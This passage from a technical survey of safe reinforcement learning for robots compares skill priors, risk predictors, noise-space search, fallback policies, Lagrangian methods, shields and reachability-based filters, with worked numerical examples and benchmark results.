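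SPiRL was the only method compared that learned to reach the goal in the maze, where skills picked uniformly at random often led to collisions. The penalty for moving away from the prior has to stay on during training, because a policy that only started from the prior soon moved away from it. Pertsch and colleagues suggest that skill priors could keep exploration safe, but they did not measure safety. In one test, they trained the prior on recordings that averaged 2.5 wall collisions each. The robot still learned to reach the goal every time, but that success rate does not show how often it hit the walls on the way.

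Weakening the penalty for diverging from the prior can also help, because a robot may need to depart from the prior in situations it covers badly. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (2024) compared a skill-learning method with and without the penalty, and the version without it reached better final performance on three mazes. In a simulated kitchen, the penalty made training unstable because the prior's spread was tiny in some states, which made the divergence enormous. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes a navigation policy, sets the penalty to zero and reports better performance, probably because the policy can then adapt to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its original data.

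Staying close to the prior does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove this with a small example. Suppose a demonstrator never touches the wall, but the prior gives touching it a probability of 1%. The prior is still a nearly perfect model of the demonstrator, with a divergence of 0.01. A task policy that copies the prior receives no penalty, yet its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite because it sometimes does something the demonstrator never does.

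Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that weighs every possible explanation of its data. In a new kind of situation, such an imitator cannot rule out simple behaviours it has never seen, so a policy can earn almost the maximum reward with only a small divergence from the imitator. The theorem does not apply directly to robot priors, which are not ideal imitators, but the gaps in the box recordings cause a similar problem. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody can yet compute their version. For language models, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against a reward whose errors are occasionally very large.

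### Predicting which skills are risky

Zhang and Guo's SSkP keeps SPiRL's skills and penalty, and adds a network that predicts the risk of each ten-step skill before the robot executes it. The network takes the state s and the abstract action z and outputs the probability of a violation.

An ordinary classifier would need examples of safe decisions, but SSkP, as described earlier, sorts decisions only into unsafe and unlabelled ones. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, a way to train a classifier from labelled examples of one class and a mixed, unlabelled set. Let P be the set of unsafe decisions and U the unlabelled set. L₁ is the average of −log p, where p is the predicted risk, so it is small when the network rates decisions as risky. L₀ is the average of −log(1 − p), which is small when it rates them as safe. The loss is

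λ · L₁(P) + max(0, L₀(U) − λ · L₀(P)),

where λ is the share of decisions that are unsafe.

*Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (2018) gives the identity behind the second term. If a share λ of the unlabelled decisions is unsafe, then L₀(U) is λ times the average for unsafe decisions plus (1 − λ) times the average for safe ones. Subtracting λ · L₀(P) leaves only the term for safe decisions, even though no decisions are labelled safe.

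For example, suppose λ is 10% and the network gives a risk of 0.8 to unsafe decisions and 0.1 to safe ones. Then L₀(P) is 1.61 and L₀(U) is 0.1 × 1.61 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.256. Subtracting λ · L₀(P) = 0.161 from L₀(U) leaves 0.095, which is the contribution of the safe decisions. Adding λ · L₁(P) = 0.022 gives a total loss of 0.117.

Without the maximum, a large network could lower the loss by memorising the data, giving every unlabelled decision a risk of 0 and every labelled one a risk close to 1. L₀(U) would then be zero while L₀(P) grew without limit, and the loss would keep falling, much like SAFER's objective. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) prevents this by not letting the difference fall below zero, since the true loss on safe decisions can never be negative.

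The identity requires the unsafe decisions hidden in U to resemble the labelled ones, which may not be the case in SSkP. Every decision that led to a violation within ten steps is already in P, so those hidden in U are near-misses and mistakes that take longer to cause harm.

Another weakness is that the skill in a training pair may be one the robot never executed. A recording that ends in a violation is often too short to encode as a full skill, so Zhang and Guo draw the skill in each pair from the skill prior, while the label describes what happened after the recorded commands. From the recordings alone, the predictor can learn how risky a state is, but little about which skills raise the risk. The robot's own trials help by adding the skill it executed, but only for the first of the ten steps. The other nine again get a skill from the prior.

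### Refining skills towards low risk

At each decision, SSkP starts from the Gaussian distribution that the task policy outputs and improves it with the cross-entropy method, a search that repeatedly samples candidates and refits the distribution to the best ones. Suppose z has one component, the policy proposes a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and larger values move the robot closer to a fall. Four samples might look like this:

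| Candidate z | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| −1.2 | 5% |
| −0.4 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 30% |
| 1.1 | 65% |

Keeping the two safest candidates gives a new mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the next round samples around −0.8. SSkP draws 512 candidates per round and keeps 64. After six rounds, it samples one skill from the final distribution for the robot to execute.

Reward affects the distribution from which the search starts, but not these rounds. If the predicted risk falls steadily as z decreases, six rounds with SSkP's settings move the mean by about 2.9 standard deviations and shrink the spread to less than 1% of its original size. The policy would pick a value that extreme about 0.2% of the time. The predictor was probably trained on few examples in that range, so the search may find skills whose risk the predictor underestimates rather than skills that are safe.

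Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four simulated robots: a four-legged Ant, a running Cheetah, a one-legged Hopper and a Humanoid. An episode ends at the first violation, which is a fall or, for the Cheetah, hitting the ground with its head. They trained each method for a million steps per run, with five runs on each robot. The score is 1,000 times the average reward per step, divided by the total number of violations.

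| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSkP | 23.5 ± 16.0 | 173.7 ± 28.7 | 8.9 ± 1.9 | 0.72 ± 0.34 |
| Recovery RL | 13.1 ± 13.2 | 146.3 ± 22.0 | 7.1 ± 1.9 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |
| CPQ | 11.8 ± 2.2 | 92.3 ± 44.7 | 6.2 ± 0.7 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| SMBPO | 28.7 ± 16.7 | 147.0 ± 37.6 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |

SSkP came second in Ant, behind SMBPO, which uses a learned model of the robot's motion to avoid unsafe states. In Humanoid, it matched Recovery RL, which switches to a learned recovery policy in risky states. SSkP led in Cheetah and Hopper by margins about as large as the standard deviations.

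The score also doesn't show whether a method is safe or just earns a lot of reward, since halving both the reward and the violations leaves it unchanged. Zhang and Guo also plot reward and violations separately. In Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, SSkP had about as many violations as the next-best method, excluding CPQ, which had the fewest but learned little. So SSkP's advantage in Hopper and Humanoid came mainly from higher reward. In Ant, SMBPO got the highest score even though it failed to learn a good policy.

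Results in Ant and Hopper got worse when Zhang and Guo replaced the six planning rounds with a single one that picks the safest of 512 candidates. Removing the risk predictor made them much worse, so the demonstrations help mostly by teaching the robot what is risky. Average predicted risk fell over the rounds for all four robots, within four rounds for Ant and Cheetah and more slowly for Hopper. This confirms that the search works, but the true risk may have fallen less than the predicted risk.

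The method needs a lot of data. With half of the demonstrations, the score fell to 19.3 in Ant and 8.0 in Hopper. With a tenth of them, it fell to 10.1 and 4.9, lower than every other method in the table.

The demonstrations consist of 100,000 steps from an SMBPO agent that had already trained for ten million steps, ten times as long as the methods in the comparison. The table excludes the falls during that training. On real hardware, the robot would have to go through those falls unless the demonstrations were recorded from an existing controller.

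### Searching the noise for a safe movement

SSkP learns what is dangerous from examples. INSPO, the noise search by Chen and colleagues, instead lets engineers specify what is dangerous when they deploy the robot. Unlike DSRL, INSPO needs no further training.

The search has to run the policy many times per step, which would take too long with an ordinary diffusion policy. INSPO therefore uses a one-step policy, which turns noise into a whole sequence of commands in a single pass through the network. It minimises

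Σⱼ max(λⱼcⱼ, 0) + λ_reg · (‖z‖² / N − 1)².

Each cⱼ measures one constraint and is positive only when the planned movement breaks it. If the arm must stay 3 cm away from an obstacle and the plan brings it to 1 cm away, c is 2. If the plan keeps it 4 cm away, c is −1 and adds nothing. The last term keeps the N-component noise close to its usual length. Before weighting, this term is 0.56 for noise of half that length and 0.04 for noise that is 10% too short.

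INSPO starts with 8 to 32 noise vectors. For each one, the policy produces a command sequence, a model of the robot's motion predicts where those commands lead, and the program moves the vector in the direction that reduces the objective. After a minimum number of rounds, the search stops as soon as at least one vector gives a safe movement for the first part of the sequence, which the robot is about to execute. If several do, the program picks the one that has moved least from its starting point, to stay close to the original behaviour. The robot executes that part of the sequence and plans again, reusing the best half of the vectors to start the next search.

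The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, followed by the success rate. For Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the second number is a score for how well the block covers the target. Any violation counts as a failure. "Best of 32" draws 32 random noise vectors and uses the one with the lowest cost.

| Test | No steering | Best of 32 | INSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
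| Push-T, exact state | 76 / 15 | 54 / 29 | 0 / 69 |
| Push-T, images | 84 / 13 | 78 / 18 | 0 / 67 |
| Moving a can, exact state | 94 / 6 | 86 / 12 | 0 / 90 |
| Moving a can, images | 94 / 6 | 96 / 4 | 2 / 88 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 92 / 8 | 94 / 6 | 2 / 82 |
| Real arm lifting a block | 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 20 / 80 |

In the simulated tests, INSPO used 32 noise vectors, and each reported result covers 50 episodes. Chen and colleagues placed two random obstacles in each Push-T scene. In the can task, the robot had to keep the can upright while avoiding a moving obstacle. In LIBERO-Spatial's ten tasks, a generalist policy follows written instructions while an obstacle crosses the usual path.

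Random sampling helped little, probably because few of the policy's usual movements go around a new obstacle. The search found movements that do, but its Push-T score was somewhat lower than the 81 the same policy scored without obstacles.

There is less evidence from the real arm. INSPO succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for the unsteered policy and 4 for random sampling. Its lead over the unsteered policy is too large to attribute to chance, but its lead over random sampling is not. Two collisions in ten attempts are consistent with a true collision rate of about 50%.

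INSPO's planning took an average of 0.03 seconds per step in Push-T. Steering a diffusion policy with gradients was nearly as safe, with collisions in 2% of episodes, but took 0.89 seconds per step. With the generalist policy, INSPO's planning time averaged 0.48 seconds and varied widely.

INSPO needs the position of each obstacle and a model of how commands move the robot, as well as the formulas for its constraints. In the image-based Push-T and can tests, Chen and colleagues gave the positions of the new obstacles only to the search. They left the obstacles out of the policy's camera images because unfamiliar objects made the policy worse, though in LIBERO-Spatial, showing the obstacle to the policy made little difference. A robot in a kitchen would need a separate vision system to find the obstacles.

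The frozen policy can only produce movements it has learned. If all of them would hit the obstacle, the search cannot find a noise vector that gives a safe movement. Chen and colleagues note that the robot then needs a fail-safe, which INSPO does not include.

### Handing over to a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built SOOPER around such a fail-safe. Their prior is a whole policy that issues motor commands and can run the robot by itself, slowly but safely, whereas the other priors in this section are distributions over abstract actions. A second policy explores, also issuing motor commands directly, with no decoder to restrict it. Engineers can train the prior in a simulator or on recordings.

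Before each step, SOOPER checks the command a that the exploring policy proposes. The robot executes it only if

C + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d.

C is the discounted cost so far in the episode and d is the budget. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot executes a and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum of C and Q(s, a) reaches d, the cautious policy chooses the command instead. The rule works because the robot takes a risk only when the cautious policy could still finish the episode within the budget.

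To estimate Q, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the robot's motion and adds a penalty to the cost wherever their predictions disagree. Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2 and the robot is at step 22, where γᵗ is about 0.8 for γ = 0.99. The exploring policy proposes a shortcut between two obstacles. The networks predict a future cost of 1.5, and their disagreement adds 2.5. The sum is 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, which exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the networks' predictions differ less and the penalty falls to 1. The sum is now 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, so the robot may try the shortcut.

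The exploring policy trains mostly inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the rule would switch to the cautious policy, and the exploring policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can safely earn more. A bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree encourages it to collect data that will make the rule less restrictive.

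Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also prove that the average loss in reward compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The safety theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The robot's motion follows a smooth function plus independent Gaussian noise, and engineers know how fast the motion, reward and cost can change.
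- The true motion always lies within the range that the learned model considers plausible.
- The cautious policy keeps within the budget under every model that fits what engineers know at the start.

Neural networks can all make the same error, so measuring their disagreement does not guarantee that the second assumption holds. The theorem also requires a very large penalty. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, its formula gives a weight of 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 3 to the cost of every step, leaving almost no room for exploration within a budget of 5. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues found that larger weights kept the robot within the budget more consistently, while smaller ones gave better performance.

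In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics, such as a pole of a different length. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five, and it matched or beat every other method that also did. It also stayed within budget when it controlled a swinging pole from camera images, and when the cautious policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

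In a hardware test, a fast remote-controlled car receiving 60 commands per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five separate training runs, the car eventually earned about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within its cost budget throughout. But the cost of driving into an obstacle is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have touched a tyre gently and still stayed within the budget.

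In further tests, the exploring policy kept triggering the rule and its costs stayed high when simulated episodes no longer ended at a handover. A fallback that only braked was safe in a navigation task, but the robot learned more slowly than with a cautious policy that could also make progress. SOOPER also stayed within budget when Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, even though this noise violates the theorem's first assumption.

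### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what engineers know about the danger and what the robot can measure while it learns.

| Method | What engineers must supply | What happens to a rewarding but dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (SPiRL) | Recordings of useful behaviour | It stays rare until the reward outweighs the penalty |
| Risk screening (SSkP) | Demonstrations that include violations, and a violation signal during training | The search avoids it if the predictor rates it as risky |
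| Noise search (INSPO) | A formula for each constraint, obstacle positions and a motion model | The search replaces it if the policy can produce a safe alternative |
| Fallback (SOOPER) | A cautious policy and a cost signal during training | The cautious policy takes over if the predicted cost reaches the budget |

A KL penalty is the easiest method to add and helps keep a task policy where its decoder works well, but it should not be the only protection against damage. If engineers can describe the danger as a distance or an angle and locate the objects involved, noise search is the most direct option, and it also handles obstacles that appear after training. If they can only recognise a violation when it happens, they have to choose between screening and a fallback. A fallback is better when a cautious policy already exists, because engineers can test its safety before the robot starts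 to explore. Screening suits robots such as the Hopper, for which even standing still is hard and a safe fallback may not exist.

The methods also combine well. SSkP already includes SPiRL's penalty, and a cautious policy could take over whenever INSPO's search finds nothing safe.

There are fewer options for the box tasks, because SAFER assumes that the new task has no violation signal and that nobody has measured the box. Engineers could still train a risk predictor on the labelled recordings and use it to screen SAFER's abstract actions, replacing the single limit with one that depends on the state. However, the predictor could not learn from the new task, and Zhang and Guo tested only predictors that did. With a contact sensor, the arm could also use a fallback, such as stopping and lifting the gripper slowly out of the box. Engineers would have to test that movement with an object in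 the gripper, since a wide object can hit the sides on the way up.

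## How action priors compare with other safe reinforcement learning methods

Most safe reinforcement learning methods do not change the robot's action space. They penalize safety violations during training, learn to predict them, or correct each command before the robot executes it. Their advantages over an action prior depend on what engineers know about the dangers and how much damage they can accept while the robot learns.

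### Constrained optimisation

Lagrangian methods solve a constrained Markov decision process by putting a price λ on cost. The policy maximises reward minus λ times the cost, while a second update adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − ξ)).

C is the average cost of recent episodes, ξ is the budget and β is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violation, which rises while the cost exceeds the budget and can fall once the policy is safe.

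In the earlier example from the box tasks, dragging the object up along the wall earns 8 points more than a careful lift and causes eight contacts. Dragging therefore scores higher as long as the penalty is below 1 point per contact. With a limit of five contacts per episode, a step size of 0.05 and a starting penalty of zero, each update adds 0.15 to the penalty while the arm keeps dragging. The penalty passes 1 after seven updates. If each update uses ten episodes, the arm has made 560 contacts by then. The policy then switches to careful lifts, contacts drop to zero, and the next update lowers the penalty to 0.80, so dragging scores higher again.

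The budget itself also permits dragging. The best mix of these two behaviours within the budget drags the object in five episodes out of eight, which averages exactly five contacts per episode.

Real training runs oscillate too. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), Cheng, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate cost estimates early in training, which distort the updates to both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. They add a quadratic penalty that makes the effective multiplier max(0, λ + ρ(C − ξ)), with the estimated future cost of each action in place of C. In the example, with ρ = 0.5, an excess of three contacts would immediately raise the multiplier by 1.5. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar penalty to stabilize a network that sets a separate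 multiplier for each state. It warns that such networks can set the multiplier too high in safe states close to a hazard.

Other remedies come from control engineering. The basic update reacts only to the accumulated excess, so Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added terms for the current excess and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a method that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but reports tests only in simulation.

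*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, considers only policies close to the current one at each update and picks the best one that meets an approximation of the constraint. The paper proves worst-case limits on how much reward an update can lose and how far it can violate the constraint.

These methods need only a cost signal. They work best when small amounts of harm, such as wear or energy use, are acceptable, or when the robot trains in a simulator and only the finished policy has to be safe.

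A trained policy may still violate constraints often. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) compared several methods on four simulated navigation tasks. At the end of training, CPO violated a constraint in 5% to 50% of episodes, depending on the task, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for violations to the standard algorithm PPO, did so in 3% to 48%. The paper's own method, CCPO, did so in 0.3% to 4.9%. CCPO learns to estimate future risk and, when the updates for reward and safety conflict, removes the parts that oppose each other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which aim to keep the average amount of violation below a limit and can meet that limit even if many episodes include a violation.

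### Safety critics and Recovery RL

A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely the robot is to violate a constraint later. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train it towards

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the state s violates a constraint and 0 if not, and an episode ends at its first violation. If a violation is certain to follow k steps later, the correct estimate is γ_risk to the power k. With γ_risk = 0.9, this is 0.35 for a violation ten steps away and 0.04 for one thirty steps away. A threshold of 0.35 therefore gives about ten steps' warning of a certain violation. Lowering it gives more warning but also blocks actions that carry only a small risk.

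In Recovery RL, the task policy is trained only to maximize reward. When the estimated risk of its proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to lower that estimate chooses the action instead. SOOPER's cautious policy has a similar role, but engineers must provide it before learning starts, while the recovery policy keeps improving as the robot learns.

After a takeover, the program stores the action the task policy proposed with the outcome of the action the robot executed, so the policy can learn what its proposals lead to. Without this step, the robot rarely completed the task, probably because the policy kept proposing the same blocked actions.

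Recovery RL learns about danger from recorded violations before the robot starts. These recordings don't have to show the task succeeding, unlike SAFER's. To record violations for the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues sent the robot towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which an arm must pull one block out of a group without toppling the others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. Recovery RL's recordings came from the same environment as the new task, while SAFER has to apply what it has learned to new boxes.

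Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL against five methods that use penalties, and gave the same pretrained critic to every method that could use one. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next-best method. The other methods often completed about as many tasks but with many more violations. On a real surgical research arm steering around obstacles from camera images, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next-best method, though over only three runs. Switching policies thus worked better than adding a penalty to the objective when the methods had the same information about danger.

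But the robot often switched to the recovery policy too late. In most tasks, that policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot could not escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a human supervisor at that point. They give no formal guarantee of safety.

In experiments, removing updates during learning hurt Recovery RL's performance much less than removing pretraining did. This points to a missing comparison between SAFER and a version of Recovery RL that relies on recordings alone, which would need no violation labels from the new task. The comparison would need care, because ending each episode at its first violation already gives the robot a safety signal.

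### Shields, masking and projection

A shield checks each command against a safety rule before the robot executes it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, compares several ways to handle unsafe commands. Masking limits the policy to safe actions, and researchers have used it mainly in grid worlds and games, where the list of actions is short. Replacement, which performed best in the benchmark, swaps an unsafe command for a safe one, and projection changes it to the nearest safe one. All of these methods require expert knowledge of verification.

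Projection is the usual choice for continuous motor commands. In the notation of Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, slightly simplified, the robot executes

Φ(s, a) = argmin ‖ã − a‖², over all ã in the safe set for s.

The safe set contains the commands that leave the robot able to meet every constraint from then on. If engineers have the correct set, the guarantee holds from the first training step, whatever the policy proposes.

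Projection can slow learning, though. If the gripper may move right at no more than 1 cm/s, proposals of 1.5, 3 and 6 cm/s all become 1 cm/s and earn the same reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that 1.5 was nearly right. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It does more harm when the projection is the last layer of the policy network, because the gradient for all three proposals is zero. Treating the projection as part of the environment works better, since the robot's value estimates can partly make up for the lost information. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction restores the signal, because 6 cm/s is penalized more than 1.5.

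Their analysis also assumes that the safe set is convex, so any weighted average of two safe commands is also safe. The earlier example of an arm approaching an obstacle breaks this assumption. Sideways speeds of at least 1 cm/s in either direction are safe and slower ones are not, so a proposal of zero has two nearest safe commands, −1 and 1 cm/s. Engineers often replace such a set with a convex part of it, which here would remove one of the two routes around the obstacle.

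Some methods combine projection's safety rules with the decoder of an action prior. *FlowPG* (2024) trains a normalizing flow on valid actions, so that every output of the policy maps to an action that is probably valid, without an optimisation at each step. It uses a uniform base distribution because a Gaussian one let the policy pick values far from the centre, which led to many violations. SAFER's limit on z addresses the same problem. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to give all valid actions equal probability, whereas a prior trained on demonstrations favours the few that are useful. If the constraints are simple enough, engineers can construct the mapping by hand instead of training it, as *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) does.

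*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves a safety layer called ATACOM, which adjusts each command so that the robot moves along a constraint's boundary instead of crossing it. This takes only simple matrix operations. However, the original layer also weakens movements away from the boundary, so a robot that comes close to a wall has trouble leaving it. The new version changes only commands that move the robot closer to the boundary. Both versions guarantee safety only if the constraint formulas and the model of the robot's motion are exact.

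### Control barrier functions and reachability

A safe set must account for the future, and control barrier functions are one way to build it. Such a function B gives each state a number, which is positive where the robot is safe. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, state the condition for a robot that acts in steps. In every safe state, at least one action must satisfy

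B(s′) ≥ α · B(s),

with α at least 0 and below 1. A filter then executes the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition.

For example, let B be the distance to the wall and α = 0.8, and suppose the gripper is 0.5 cm away. After the next step, it must still be at least 0.4 cm away. At ten steps per second, the gripper may approach at up to 1 cm/s in that step and 0.8 cm/s in the one after, and it never reaches the wall.

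This barrier function B works only for a robot that can change its speed instantly. The gripper in an earlier example moved at 10 cm/s towards a wall 2 cm away, with brakes that slow it by 20 cm/s every second. Its barrier function has to be the distance left after braking, d − v²/40, where d is the distance to the wall in cm and v is the speed in cm/s. This gives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 cm, which means the gripper can't stop in time. A filter using this function would have acted earlier, because the highest safe speed 2 cm from the wall is about 8.9 cm/s.

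Finding a valid B for a complicated robot is hard. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one from a motion model and a margin ℓ(s), such as the current distance to the nearest obstacle:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts in state s and acts as safely as possible. The robot can stay safe forever from s exactly when V(s) is not negative. The computation needed to find V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Neural networks can approximate V for larger problems, but the safety guarantee is lost.

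Researchers have also applied reachability to camera images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a world model to predict how a compressed version of the images will change after each action, and a classifier to recognise failures such as spills. It then learns V inside the world model, so the robot does not have to cause further failures. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users set the constraint at run time by giving the filter an image of the situation to avoid.

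Early versions of these filters switch abruptly to a safety policy when V gets too low. A barrier function makes gentler corrections, but a classifier's output is a poor margin for it. The output stays almost constant until just before a failure and then drops sharply, so it cannot be used to compare the safety of different actions. Nakamura and colleagues add a penalty that makes the margin change gradually, using the same yes-or-no labels. They train V on the task policy's actions as well as the safety policy's, because the task policy's actions are the ones the filter evaluates.

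Reachability can also guide the policy's training instead of correcting its actions. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) train a diffusion policy by trial and error. Where a safe action exists, the policy learns to seek reward among the actions that a reachability critic rates as safe. Elsewhere, it learns to reduce the worst future violation. A diffusion policy suits this because safe actions may form separate groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a Gaussian policy that covers both groups also covers the unsafe actions between them. In simulated flight tasks, a Lagrangian method allowed more unsafe behaviour than Safe Score Matching, and other reachability methods tended to be more cautious. Because the critic is learned, Li and colleagues do not claim that the trained policy is guaranteed to be safe.

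Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, keep a proof of safety by using reachability only for motion that engineers can bound. Their filter, PACS, turns a diffusion policy's planned commands into a path. At every check, it computes the regions that the robot and nearby moving objects could reach while the robot follows the path a little further and then brakes. If the robot's region overlaps an object's, the robot brakes along its planned path, using the last stopping motion that passed the check. The proof assumes known limits on the objects' speed and acceleration, and on measurement and path-tracking errors.

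### Five points of comparison

The table treats each family in its usual form. Individual methods can differ.

| Method | What engineers must supply | When it protects the robot | How far ahead it looks | Proof and its conditions | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action prior with a limit (SAFER) | Labelled violations from related tasks | From the first step, without a firm bound | One step, apart from patterns in the recordings | Some limit is safe, under assumptions that real flows can break | Lost reward if the limit excludes useful commands; little computing at run time |
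| Lagrangian methods | A cost signal in the new task | Mainly at the end of training | The whole episode, on average | Average cost within budget at convergence, in idealised settings | Violations during training; unstable prices |
| CPO | A cost signal in the new task | Approximately, after each update | The whole episode, on average | A limit on how far one update can exceed the budget | Small, cautious updates |
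| Recovery RL | Recorded violations and a violation signal | From the first step, if the critic is right | The future, with more weight on the next few steps | None | A second policy and a critic to train |
| Projection | The set of safe commands in each state | At every step | As far as the safe set accounts for | No violations if the set is correct | An optimisation at each step; slower learning |
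| Barrier functions and reachability with a known model | A motion model, a safety formula and error bounds | At every step | The whole future | No violations within the stated bounds | Heavy computation for complex robots; caution |
| Filters on learned image representations | Images with labelled failures and varied recordings | At every step, if the learned estimates are right | The future, as the world model predicts it | None | Training a world model; lost reward if the filter stalls the robot |

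The methods differ most clearly in the safety information they need from the new task. SAFER needs none, only labelled violations from related tasks. A filter on learned images can also run without new labels, so this advantage is not unique to priors. But a prior also provides knowledge of how to do the task, whereas a filter can stop an arm from hitting the box without making it more likely to grasp the object.

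Protection during training matters most on real hardware. A Lagrangian method starts with little information about which actions are dangerous and learns from violations, such as the 560 contacts in the example. SAFER's action prior gives the arm some protection before its first move, though the box tasks showed how incomplete that protection can be.

The proofs are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions. Projection never fails if the safe set is correct, but engineers have to find that set. The proof for PACS does not depend on the diffusion policy, but it fails if a person moves faster than the assumed limit. SAFER's proposition depends on how well a flow has separated safe commands from unsafe ones. Nobody can check this for every state, whereas a robot's braking distance or a sensor's error is far easier to measure.

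Few studies test priors directly against these methods, and nobody appears to have run SAFER and a constraint-based method on the same tasks. The closest evidence comes from other priors. SSkP roughly matched or narrowly beat Recovery RL, and LSPC stayed within safety limits that the constrained decision transformer often exceeded. A constrained method was safer than the prior of Karimpanal and colleagues but learned the task poorly. These results don't show how SAFER would compare, because SSkP and the constrained method received safety information that SAFER does not receive, and LSPC learned from logs of the task itself.

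### A known no-go zone

When a robot arm works next to a fixed cabinet that it must never touch, engineers can measure the cabinet and already know how the arm moves. They should therefore specify the rule directly instead of training a prior to approximate it from examples.

In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) tested a controller that ranks obstacle avoidance above the movement the robot is learning, so the robot can explore only with motions that don't interfere with avoidance. In simulation, an arm learning to reach a target collided in 4 of 10 training trials without this ranking and in none with it.

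But the rule did not help the arm learn. None of the ten trials with it reached a working policy within 300 attempts. When Lundell and colleagues also confined the gripper to a plane containing the target, which reduced the search from three dimensions to two, all ten trials succeeded, after 84 attempts on average. They had to know the right plane in advance. When nobody knows it, an action prior could play a similar role. For this case, the best design is a hard rule for the cabinet and, if learning is slow, a prior for the task.

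### A fragile object

Nakamura and colleagues tested a robot on lifting an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Sweets on the table are easy to see in an image, although the way a soft bag bends is hard to describe with a formula. They started with a diffusion policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, and ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

Without a filter, the robot spilled sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A filter that switched to a safety policy prevented every spill, but success stayed at 38% because the robot stalled in the remaining trials. Nakamura and colleagues' barrier function also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%. By the earlier formula, the true spill rate could still be up to about 5% after 60 trials without a spill, and three starting positions are a narrow sample. The filter could judge 7,600 candidate actions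 in about 10 milliseconds, so computing time is not an obstacle here.

SAFER could use the same kind of label. However, the filter can look ahead and reject a grip that will cause a spill two seconds later, whereas SAFER's labels would mark only the spill itself. A prior is more attractive if the robot will handle many different fragile objects and has recordings of successful handling to learn from. Building its training set also doesn't require an accurate world model, which is hard to learn for soft or crumbling objects.

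Constrained optimisation is a poor choice for this case on real hardware, because the robot has to spill bags to learn how to avoid spills. If the damage is invisible, like a hairline crack in a glass, a prior or an image-based filter would need another sensor, such as a force sensor.

### A fast robot that cannot stop at once

A robot arm that moves at 1 m/s and can decelerate at 5 m/s² needs 0.2 seconds and 10 cm to stop. If a person's hand can approach at up to 2 m/s, it can cover another 40 cm in that time. The arm therefore has to start braking when the hand is still 50 cm away, even though each command leading up to a collision would look harmless on its own.

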